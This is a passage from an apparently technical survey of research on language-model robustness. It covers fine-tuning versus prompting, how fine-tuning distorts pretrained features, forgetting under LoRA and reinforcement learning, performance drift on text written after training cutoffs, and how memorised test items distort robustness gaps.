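Models with specialised pretraining still need varied instruction tuning. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, some medical models did poorly with zero-shot prompts but improved substantially with five examples. The study suggests that their developers had tuned them on too narrow a range of tasks, often medical exam questions. The same weakness is more severe in a legal model. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) asked models whether French court decisions implicitly cite a given legal provision, and measured the correlation between their answers and the correct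 ones. SaulLM-7B, which has extra pretraining on legal text, had the highest correlation after training on the task, at 0.47. With a zero-shot prompt, it answered "yes" 95% of the time, and the correlation was 0.03.

The other instruction-tuned models in that study, with up to 70 billion parameters, also tended to answer "yes". This tendency can produce a small gap, as it did in BOSS, because a model that gives the same answer everywhere has little accuracy to lose when the text changes.

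Some legal tasks are easy for prompted models. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) had seven models sort Ukrainian court documents by type of case. Without any examples, the best two, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, were right on 98.9% of 273 documents. The experiment had no source dataset for these models, so their out-of-distribution gap can't be calculated. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy of four of the seven, including Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 6.2 points. In a harder task, predicting the outcome of the case from the document, examples lowered Mistral Large 3's accuracy from 91.6% to 85.3%. A company with a strong prompted model should therefore compare prompts with and without examples on its own text.

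## Experiments on whether fine-tuning erodes robustness

Even when a prompted model works well, fine-tuning it on labelled Amazon reviews usually makes it more accurate on reviews. But training on one kind of text may damage what the model learned in pretraining. The claim that fine-tuning erodes robustness can mean three different things. The model may label fewer tweets correctly than before, which is a loss of OOD accuracy. It may do worse on tweets than its score on reviews would predict, which is low effective robustness. Or it may get worse at other tasks, such as translation, which is forgetting.

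On the invented baseline from earlier, a model that scores 80% on reviews should score 70% on tweets, and one that scores 90% on reviews should score 82.5% on tweets. Suppose a prompted model scores 80% on reviews and 75% on tweets, and fine-tuning raises those scores to 90% and 82.5%. Its effective robustness falls from 5 points to zero, even though it labels 75 more tweets per thousand correctly. Neither figure measures whether the model has lost other abilities, such as translation.

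### Question-answering models on and above the line

Awadalla and colleagues tested SQuAD models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters on 15 other question-answering datasets. Four of the datasets were the Wikipedia, *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon sets from 2020. The rest drew on sources such as medical articles, film plots, trivia and English exams from China.

The baseline models were fully fine-tuned with a new output layer trained to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage. In prompt fine-tuning, the model kept its original output layer and learned to write the answer as text. For in-context learning, the prompt included one or four SQuAD examples.

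Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders with the new output layer all followed the same line, while zero-shot and in-context models lay well above it. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning was therefore associated with lower effective robustness but not lower OOD accuracy. As in BOSS, much of the prompted models' smaller gap came from their lower ID scores.

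That comparison mixes models of very different sizes. The team got a cleaner result by fine-tuning GPT-style models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the models' SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. Each model is compared with itself, so size can't explain the decline. But effective robustness alone doesn't show whether scores on the other datasets fell or only rose more slowly than expected.

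Training only a small number of parameters, with adapters, LoRA or prefix tuning (which trains a few extra vectors placed before the input), made models neither noticeably more nor less robust than full fine-tuning did. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness, made no noticeable difference either.

The team's finding that size hardly matters is based only on fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. In prompt fine-tuning with few examples, the two largest models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were more robust than the smaller ones, but the team could not tell whether this was due to their size or their architecture.

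Results on individual datasets sometimes differed from the average. On SearchQA, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, with GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT as exceptions. The test procedure may partly explain this. In the in-context tests, the team cut each test passage to 200 tokens, and SearchQA's passages, which come from search results, are much longer than SQuAD's. Any answer after the cut was missing from the model's input.

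Prompting has less of an advantage on other tasks. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of applying BERT Base to natural language inference and sentiment analysis. They trained it on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results to compare methods at equal in-distribution scores. Prompt fine-tuning had higher average effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning when examples were few, but the advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 examples in natural language inference and about 130 in sentiment analysis.

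Zero-shot prompting fell on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning, even though it uses no ID examples. If exposure to ID data were the only problem, zero-shot prompting should have landed above that trend.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned five sizes of BERT. Larger models had higher average effective robustness in sentiment analysis, but not in natural language inference or question answering. But effective robustness fell with size when models were fine-tuned on SST and tested on IMDb, because larger models did better on SST's single sentences but no better on IMDb's long reviews. In a separate test with RoBERTa models, increasing the pretraining text from 10 million to a billion tokens raised average robustness in natural language inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering.

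### How fine-tuning could distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism by which fine-tuning can reduce robustness. A pretrained network turns an input into a set of numbers, its features, and an output layer turns the features into an answer. A new output layer usually starts with random weights, and full fine-tuning changes it and the features together until they fit the training examples. The features change for inputs that resemble those examples and stay much the same for other inputs. The output layer is therefore fitted to the altered features and works less well on unfamiliar text, whose features have hardly changed.

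For example, suppose a text has two measurable properties, c (complaints about refunds) and s (angry slang). Pretraining has combined them into one feature, f = c + s, and the correct score for unhappiness is 2f. The training reviews contain complaints but no slang, so s is zero in all of them.

If we train only the output weight v, it reaches 2, and the model also scores slang correctly. If we train everything, with v starting at zero, the weight on c inside the feature grows as well. The weight on s stays at 1, because s is zero in every review and so has no effect on the training error. With very small training steps, the model ends up with

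f = 1.6c + s

v = 1.25

Reviews still get the right score, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But a tweet full of slang gets 1.25s instead of 2s.

The harm occurs here even with arbitrarily small steps, so it does not depend on large early updates. Stopping early doesn't help either, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good enough and the shift is large, full fine-tuning has a higher OOD error at every point in training than tuning the output layer alone.

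Their remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the feature unchanged.

All their experiments used images. The table gives average accuracy over six ID test sets and ten OOD ones.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
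| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Here full fine-tuning had lower OOD accuracy, as well as lower effective robustness, than training the output layer alone. About a third of its average accuracy deficit comes from DomainNet, where models learn from sketches and are tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning also did worse on DomainNet's ID test, so the shift doesn't fully explain the deficit there. On the two shifts where the new images closely matched the old ones, full fine-tuning did better than training the output layer alone, which is consistent with the theory.

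The remedy does not always work, even on images. In the ImageNet results of *Lipsum-FT* (2024), training the output layer first averaged 44.9% over four shifted test sets, while plain fine-tuning averaged 47.4%. The models in *Lipsum-FT* can classify images before any fine-tuning, so they may already have a usable output layer, which would leave the first stage little to fix.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) tests the remedy on text with RoBERTa Base. Its 13 classification datasets include the Amazon reviews, tweets, SST and DynaSent from BOSS. The paper reports that training the output layer before fine-tuning beat plain fine-tuning on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution text, and changed the features less. With LoRA on RTE, an inference dataset, the features moved an average distance of 4.6 when the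 output layer was trained first, compared with 10.6 when it was not.

Tomihari and Sato add a second reason for the smaller change in the features. On RTE, the first stage made the output layer's weights about 40 times larger overall. With larger weights, a small change in the features is enough to change the answer a lot. Large weights can also make the model overconfident. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation data largely corrected this without changing which label scored highest.

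A related study, *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), examines whether a fine-tuned model can recognise when a text is unfamiliar. A model could get worse at this and still label the text correctly.

A random output layer can't fully explain why fine-tuning erodes robustness in language models. The GPT models in the SQuAD experiments kept their original output layer during prompt fine-tuning, and their effective robustness still fell as they trained on more examples.

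### The same model, fine-tuned and prompted

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that earlier comparisons had often set small fine-tuned models against much larger prompted ones. They compared the two methods on seven OPT decoders, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples in the main comparison. For natural language inference, the examples came from MNLI or RTE and the OOD test was HANS. For duplicate questions, the OOD test was PAWS-QQP. Both tests target reliance on words shared by the two sentences in a pair.

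When the team chose among fine-tuning checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning and in-context learning had average HANS scores within about 3 points of each other for every model up to 2.7 billion parameters. Many of those models scored close to chance, so this agreement means little. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points. At 30 billion, the methods tied when the examples came from MNLI, and in-context learning led by 2 points when they came from RTE.

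Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning for the 30-billion-parameter model, but this conclusion fits only the results in which they chose checkpoints by out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Choosing this way requires labelled OOD data, though not much. In fine-tuning runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 OOD examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones.

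The 30-billion-parameter model with in-context examples beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model on HANS by 7 points with MNLI examples and 11 with RTE examples. Model size largely explains this gap, so comparing only these two models could mislead readers into blaming fine-tuning.

The team found similar results on RTE with Pythia, another family of decoders. LoRA also performed much like full fine-tuning. The duplicate-question results are less useful, because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat a baseline that always gives the more common label.

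These results are compatible with those of Awadalla and colleagues. Mosbach's team compared OOD accuracy directly, while Awadalla's team compared it with the accuracy that a SQuAD score predicts. More training can raise OOD accuracy and still leave it further below that prediction. When Mosbach's team used more examples, up to 128, the larger OPT models did better on HANS. In the SQuAD experiments, more examples moved the GPT models closer to the line for fine-tuned models.

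The amount of training also differed. SQuAD has almost 90,000 training questions, so a model trained on all of them has had far more opportunity to specialize than one trained on 16 examples. Awadalla's team found that prompt fine-tuning on few examples preserved some robustness. Mosbach's main experiments likewise kept the original output layer. When Mosbach's team tried a randomly initialized output layer on RTE, performance was worse overall.

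HANS tests whether a model relies on one shortcut, shared words, whereas the 15 question-answering datasets differ from SQuAD in topic, style and length. A model could stop relying on shared words and still struggle with medical articles. Neither team fine-tuned a model with tens of billions of parameters on tens of thousands of examples, so their results leave open how much robustness such a model would lose.

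### Smaller changes to the weights

LoRA made little difference to OOD performance in either study, but it may do more to prevent forgetting. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. With standard settings, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's performance on other tasks. Some of that protection may come from learning less. A company that wants one model for sentiment, translation and customer questions may accept slightly worse sentiment classification to preserve performance on the other tasks.

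Another option is to fine-tune every weight and then go part of the way back. If θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that this improved image classifiers' accuracy under distribution shift while keeping their ID accuracy high.

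The evidence for language models is more about forgetting earlier skills than about robustness to new kinds of data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of a three-billion-parameter model from before and after it was trained on human preferences. This gave a better trade-off between learning the preferences and keeping earlier language skills than the other methods they tried. The result doesn't establish that averaging would make a classifier trained on reviews more accurate on tweets.

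### Models pretrained for longer

More pretraining normally improves a base model, but it may also make the model easier to damage through fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to three trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations labelled with human preferences, the checkpoint trained on three trillion tokens did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC's science questions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

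AlpacaEval tests instruction following, which the tuning was meant to improve. Springer and colleagues call ARC and their other general benchmarks OOD, but these are different tasks rather than new text for the same task. The decline on them therefore counts as forgetting in the sense used here.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single training run, so the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, differed between them. To remove that difference, the team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. Models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. The same happened when the team fine-tuned the models with a fixed learning rate.

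A simple linear model suggests why. It learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². If noise with variance γ² then disturbs the weights of a network with d dimensions, the new feature also adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error. The net change is at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

so further pretraining makes the disturbed model worse once σ is below 2dγ². Late in pretraining, the remaining features are weak, and each gives the noise one more thing to spoil.

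Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task, much as LoRA does. With the learning rate tuned for the best ID results, longer pretraining eventually hurt the model's predictions of web text on four of the six fine-tuning datasets shown. On two of the six, it also hurt performance on the fine-tuning task.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to three trillion tokens. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. If that ratio sets the threshold, which the experiments don't establish, a seven-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, so the question matters for small models with very long pretraining. Much larger models would need far more text.

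### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, some of which it would have been very unlikely to write, while reinforcement learning trains it to favour those of its own answers that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on the new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model's distribution of answers on the new task had moved from the original one.

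*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage in reducing forgetting to training on data the model itself produces. It also reports that data that only roughly matches the model's current answers can reduce forgetting. If this explanation is right, a company could get some of the benefit in supervised training by training on the model's own correct answers.

Forgetting is also a separate question from accuracy under distribution shift. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) comes closer to testing the latter. It uses a card game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, and changes the value of face cards between training and testing. Models trained with reinforcement learning could apply the new rule, but those trained with supervised fine-tuning could not. However, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of this failure to training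 with a fixed prompt. When the instructions varied during training, supervised models handled unseen versions of them well. A change in the rules of a card game is also very different from a change in the type of text, such as from reviews to tweets.

A model trained on its own answers can still get worse if the reward covers only part of what users want. For example, constraint training lowered the general quality of Tülu 3's answers.

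## Tests on text written after the training data ends

Text written after the training cutoff is the cleanest natural shift for a model pretrained on the public web, because it cannot have been in the pretraining data. The company can test a model on such text by labelling a few hundred tweets posted after the cutoff.

A model cannot have trained on text written after its training data ends, but the shift is often mild, since most of next year's tweets will use this year's words. These tests also cover only change over time, so a model that does well on next year's tweets may still fail on legal contracts.

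### What can spoil the test

A web page's collection date is a poor guide to when its contents were new. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the *TiC-LM* benchmark from 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, dated from May 2013 to July 2024, and they note that newer snapshots can contain outdated text. In their experiments, models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best after training on snapshots from years later.

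The reported cutoff date may also be wrong. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated "effective cutoffs" by testing models on successive versions of the same source. These often differed drastically from the dates that developers reported, and one model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources. If a model's knowledge of Wikipedia stops a year before its reported cutoff, a test that counts text from that year as familiar will lower the model's score on familiar text. If training continued past the reported date, the model had already seen some of the text that the test counts as unseen. Both errors make the gap between familiar and unseen text look smaller than it is.

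*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about dated events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well about events from early 2021 to late 2024. On later events, its score dropped and it refused to answer much more often. Developers often train chat models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, so a lower score on those events may partly reflect that training. Grok-4's refusals seem to start at about the point where its knowledge ends.

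Later text can also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the model's age. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa Large to find names in tweets from a single year, then tested it on tweets from later years. Its F1 score was about ten points higher on the 2019 tweets than on the 2018 tweets, whichever earlier year it had trained on, so the 2019 tweets were evidently easier. A fair test therefore needs a second model trained on text from the test period, so that it measures the target drop instead of the source drop.

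### Older and newer training text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) pretrained decoders with 287 million parameters on two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts. For each collection, they trained one model on text that ended in September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period, 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 test documents, 1,000 from each month.

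The researchers compared the two perplexities within each month, because some months had longer documents, which raised perplexity.

| Collection | Control's perplexity | Older model's perplexity | Increase | Share of control's documents from the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

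The older model fell further behind over the two years on all three collections. The overall increases are hard to compare between collections because the CustomNews control had far more text from the test period than the WMT control did.

On WMT, the older model's performance declined fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Its perplexity was about 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. This may matter little for sentiment analysis, since a company can often tell that a customer is angry without recognising a politician's name.

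Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 448 million parameters, on the older news text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller model's, but rose over time at a rate that was not significantly different. By late 2019, the 287-million-parameter control, whose training data included two years of newer text, outperformed the larger model on both news collections.

This is weak evidence about scale. A 60% increase is about two-thirds of a doubling, whereas the largest model in the experiments by Kaplan's team was about two million times the size of the smallest. A difference in slope too small to detect over two-thirds of a doubling could still matter over ten doublings. The experiment also compared the 60% larger model with the smaller control, so it does not show how far the larger model fell behind an up-to-date model of its own size.

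Li and colleagues compared models with one and three billion parameters. They trained each model on monthly snapshots in order, measured its loss on later months, and subtracted the loss of a same-sized model trained on all the months together. Averaged over all pairs of training and later test months, the difference was 0.154 for the smaller model and 0.161 for the larger one, or about 17% and 17.5% higher perplexity. The larger model had a slightly bigger difference under all ten training methods they tried. Because each model was compared with one of its own size, these figures don't show that the larger model predicted future text worse.

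More training text had a clearer effect. Doubling it from 220 billion to 440 billion tokens lowered the three-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.016 on later months and by 0.038 on the current month, so the gap between the two losses grew from 0.134 to 0.156.

The kind of text matters much more than the difference between those two sizes. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on 440 billion tokens, the gap from the model trained on all months was 0.175 on future documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016. The gap was 0.065 for NumPy, which dates from 1995, and only 0.013 for answers on a mathematics forum. On Wikipedia, it was 0.072 for passages with changed facts and 0.056 for passages with unchanged ones, so even stable facts became somewhat harder to predict.

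*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) reports a similar contrast for 14 public models. A program can use a language model to compress text, and the better the model predicts the text, the smaller the compressed file. Many of the models compressed text from after their training cutoffs much less well than earlier text, though the decline was smaller for Mistral and Llama 2. The models had difficulty with news and code but not with scientific papers. They differed in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

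### Why two studies disagree about tasks

Higher loss does not necessarily lower task accuracy, and the two main studies of task performance seem to disagree about how often it does. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) found in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* that old training data lowered scores on most of their eight tasks, sometimes severely. Agarwal and Nenkova found that models do not necessarily deteriorate and that some improve.

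Much of the disagreement arises because the studies held different things fixed. Agarwal and Nenkova measured deterioration by testing one model on successive periods, so changes in the difficulty of the test data affected the result. Luu and colleagues fixed the test period and varied the age of the labelled training data.

In Agarwal and Nenkova's experiment with Amazon reviews, RoBERTa Base trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 had an F1 score for negative reviews of 69.9 on the next three years and 73.9 on 2016 to 2018. The score rose because the later reviews were easier to classify. The older training data still hurt performance, since the same model trained on reviews from 2013 to 2015 scored 78.9 on the 2016 to 2018 test, five points higher.

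Those five points come from labels 12 years older, or about 0.4 points a year. Luu and colleagues found a loss of 0.26 points a year for predicting Yelp ratings. Both studies also used the same collection of tweets. Luu's team fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify names as people, places or organisations, and it lost about one point a year. Agarwal and Nenkova's task was harder because the model also had to find the names. RoBERTa Large lost 2.2 points on it from labels that were four years older, or about half a point a year. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the losses per year in the two studies no longer look far apart.

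The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Agarwal and Nenkova used only tasks where the correct label for a text does not depend on the date. Luu and colleagues included guessing whether a US politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat, where scores fell by 7.7 points a year, and identifying which of three publishers an article came from, where they fell by 5.5.

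For the politicians' tweets, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 2015 data scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about as well as guessing between two labels. When fine-tuned on labeled tweets from 2020, it scored 78.0 on the 2020 tweets. About 30 points of the 43-point source drop were therefore target drop, and the other 13 arose because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Some cues probably changed meaning too, since a complaint about the president suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020.

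A bigger model can't infer that reversal from 2015 labels alone. It might if its pretraining data covered the later politics, but fine-tuning on the old labels would still teach it the old association. Classifying reviews as positive or negative is safer because "I want a refund" has kept its meaning.

Pretraining seems to have reduced how much a classifier's performance drops on newer text. Agarwal and Nenkova trained an LSTM with random initial word vectors to assign *New York Times* articles to sections of the paper. On the last test period, it scored 20.6 points lower when trained on the oldest labeled data than when trained on the newest. RoBERTa Base lost 8.4 points in the same comparison. Earlier studies that used bag-of-words models may therefore overstate how fast a pretrained classifier gets worse.

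### Old labels and old pretraining text

A fine-tuned model's pretraining data and its fine-tuning data can both become outdated. Luu and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on tweets from 2020, then fine-tuned it on the 2015 labels. Its score on the politicians' 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8, far below the 78.0 it reached with new labels.

Continued pretraining helped more on a task with scientific abstracts, mostly because it exposed the model to scientific writing. The date of the extra text hardly mattered. GPT-2 fine-tuned on labels from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. More pretraining on papers from before 2000 raised the score to 66.4, while papers from the test period raised it to 66.8.

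Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, isolated the effect of the pretraining data's age by training models from scratch. They made four versions of the C4 web corpus, ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter decoder on each. They then fine-tuned every model on labeled data from each available year and tested it on every year. They repeated the experiment with a 20-million-parameter decoder.

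The table shows the average points lost for each year between the training data and the test. A negative number means older data was slightly better.

| Task | Old labels: 20 million | Old labels: 1.5 billion | Old pretraining text: 20 million | Old pretraining text: 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a news publisher | 5.82 | 5.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Summarising news | 0.80 | 2.91 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
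| Politicians' party on Twitter | 3.74 | 4.93 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Types of name in tweets | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Identifying an AI conference | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.36 | 2.84 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

For the larger model, a one-year gap between the labels and the test text lowered scores about seven times as much as a one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test text. Old pretraining text still lowered scores when the labels came from the test year, and a five-year gap would lower them by about two points on average. Scores fell more steeply when the test text was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older.

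Old pretraining text reduced the larger model's performance more than the smaller model's on four of the five tasks. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use subtle information about time. A 20-million-parameter model probably learns so little about any particular year that pretraining on text from the wrong year barely affects its performance. The two models also differ in how much performance they lose from old labels, but this difference is less convincing because nearly all of it comes from summarisation.

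The larger model can still be the better choice even though its performance decays faster. It loses 0.33 points more than the smaller model for each year of pretraining age, so if it started five points ahead, it would keep its lead for about 15 years at that rate.

Agarwal and Nenkova, by contrast, found that larger models usually lost less performance when trained on old labels. The next table shows how many points each model would gain on the last test period if it trained on the newest labels instead of the oldest. The label sets are four years apart for the tweets and 12 years apart for the other tasks. "Small" means a distilled version, with 65 million parameters for BERT and 82 million for RoBERTa. The large models have about 350 million.

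| Task | BERT: small | BERT: base | BERT: large | RoBERTa: small | RoBERTa: base | RoBERTa: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 10.8 | 9.3 | – | 6.3 | 5.0 | – |
| Sections of the *New York Times* | 12.3 | 11.9 | – | 10.5 | 8.4 | – |
| Restoring capital letters | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Both results may arise because larger models retain more of their pretraining text. BERT's pretraining text runs to about 2018 and RoBERTa's to about 2019, so the pretrained models in Agarwal and Nenkova's tests had probably been trained on text from the test years. Retaining more of that text would make a larger model less dependent on its old labels. In Longpre's experiment, the pretraining text itself was out of date, so a model that relied on it more would perform worse. If this explanation is right, scale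 helps with old labels as long as the pretraining text is recent, and makes recent pretraining text more valuable.

These results also complicate comparisons between models released years apart. A newer model is often larger, but its pretraining text is also closer in time to any new test, so part of its advantage on that test may come from the newer text rather than its size. An older benchmark can favor the older model. Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on text up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than earlier models.

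The largest model in these controlled size comparisons has three billion parameters. Models in current use are often far larger and instruction-tuned. The WildChat time comparison suggested that the prompts used for instruction tuning can also become outdated.

### Keeping a model current

If models drift in a regular direction as the world changes, a developer could in principle extend the trend. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on language and image tasks with models of 70 million to 770 million parameters. One method takes the weights of the latest model, θₜ, and of an earlier one trained on data from Δt months before, and moves further in the same direction:

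θ_future = θₜ + α × (θₜ − θₜ₋Δₜ) / Δt

The number α sets the size of the step. The team also tried averaging past models and shrinking all the latest model's weights towards zero. No method consistently beat using the latest model unchanged, and only shrinking the weights consistently avoided doing worse. The best α was sometimes negative, so the most useful step would have been towards the past.

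Madaan and colleagues argue that without new data or strong assumptions about how the world changes, the future can differ arbitrarily from the past. In one of their news experiments, a model trained once, in January 2012, eventually had about 30% higher perplexity than one updated every month.

New text is therefore hard to replace, but a developer may not need to retrain from scratch to use it. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their older model on articles as they arrived. Its perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98 on scientific abstracts, below the control's 21.38, but only from 22.45 to 22.17 on WMT news. Updating 198,000 of the 287 million parameters worked nearly as well. Continued training also made the model forget older text. Li and colleagues reduced such forgetting by mixing old snapshots with new ones. On general web text, their best mixture roughly matched a series of models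 retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

Agarwal and Nenkova found a cheap partial substitute for new human labels when training classifiers. They used a model trained on old labels to label newer text, then trained another model on both sets. With RoBERTa, this added an average of 1.4 points on Amazon reviews, compared with 2.5 from new human labels, but only 1.0 point on *New York Times* sections, compared with 5.8. If the first model mislabels text on a new topic, the second will learn those errors.

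In retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which supplies facts the model lacks without changing its parameters. Two experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues suggest what retrieval could change, though they did not test a search system. When models answered questions about who held government posts in 2019 without a document to consult, accuracy fell as their pretraining text got older. When the prompt included the relevant news story, a model trained on text to the end of 2008 and one trained to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 F1 on questions about stories from 2009. However, the two models' training data ended only a year apart, and the researchers had already found the right story for them. A real system has to detect that it needs a document, find a current one and keep it available to the model. On newly common words, the older model's perplexity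 was 695 at the first use in an article. At the second use, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's memory and over 2,700 if it was not. Retrieval also does not by itself correct a classifier's outdated labels. A search could supply the company's model with the meaning of a new slang word, but a classifier fine-tuned on old reviews may still give the word its old sentiment.

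## Audits of whether test text was already in the pretraining data

Most of the test sets used to compare models of different sizes have been public for years, so a model pretrained on the web may have memorized some of the answers. A larger model could then show a smaller performance gap between reviews and tweets because it memorized more, without being more robust.

### Test items, task examples and ordinary tweets

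Suppose the company tests its models on the SemEval tweets. If the pretraining data included those tweets with their labels, a model could score well by repeating the labels. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, call this test data contamination. It counts as cheating even if the developer never knew, because the score doesn't measure how well the model labels tweets it hasn't seen.

The pretraining data could instead include SemEval's labelled training tweets but not its test tweets. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination. The model's skill on SemEval tweets is then real, but the test is no longer zero-shot. If such a model is compared with a classifier fine-tuned on reviews, only the first has been trained on labelled tweets.

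Finally, the pretraining data could include millions of ordinary tweets without sentiment labels. This broader coverage would help the company with future tweets, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model copes with unfamiliar text.

The effect on scores can depend on the kind of contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that several kinds of altered test examples raised scores more than other text from the same domain did.

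### How memorized items change the gap

Let c be the share of OOD test items that a model has memorized and a its accuracy on the rest. If it gets every memorized item right, its observed score is

c + (1 − c)a

If a model scores 90% on ID text and would score 70% on unseen OOD text, memorizing 30% of the OOD items raises its OOD score to 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The table also shows the effect of memorized items in the ID test or in both tests.

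| Memorized items | ID score | OOD score | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 30% of the OOD test | 90 | 79 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 30% of the ID test | 93 | 70 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 30% of both | 93 | 79 | 14 | 3.0 |

Memorizing out-of-distribution test items nearly halves the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, even though the model generalizes no better. Memorizing in-distribution items widens the gap. When the model has memorized the same share of both tests, both error rates fall by the same proportion, so the absolute gap shrinks by 30% but the ratio of the error rates stays the same.

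Contamination can also mimic an effect of scale. Suppose a small and a large model would both score 90% in-distribution and 70% out-of-distribution (OOD) on clean tests, but the small one has memorized the answers to 5% of the OOD items and the large one to 30%. Their observed gaps are 18.5 and 11 points, so the larger model looks more robust.

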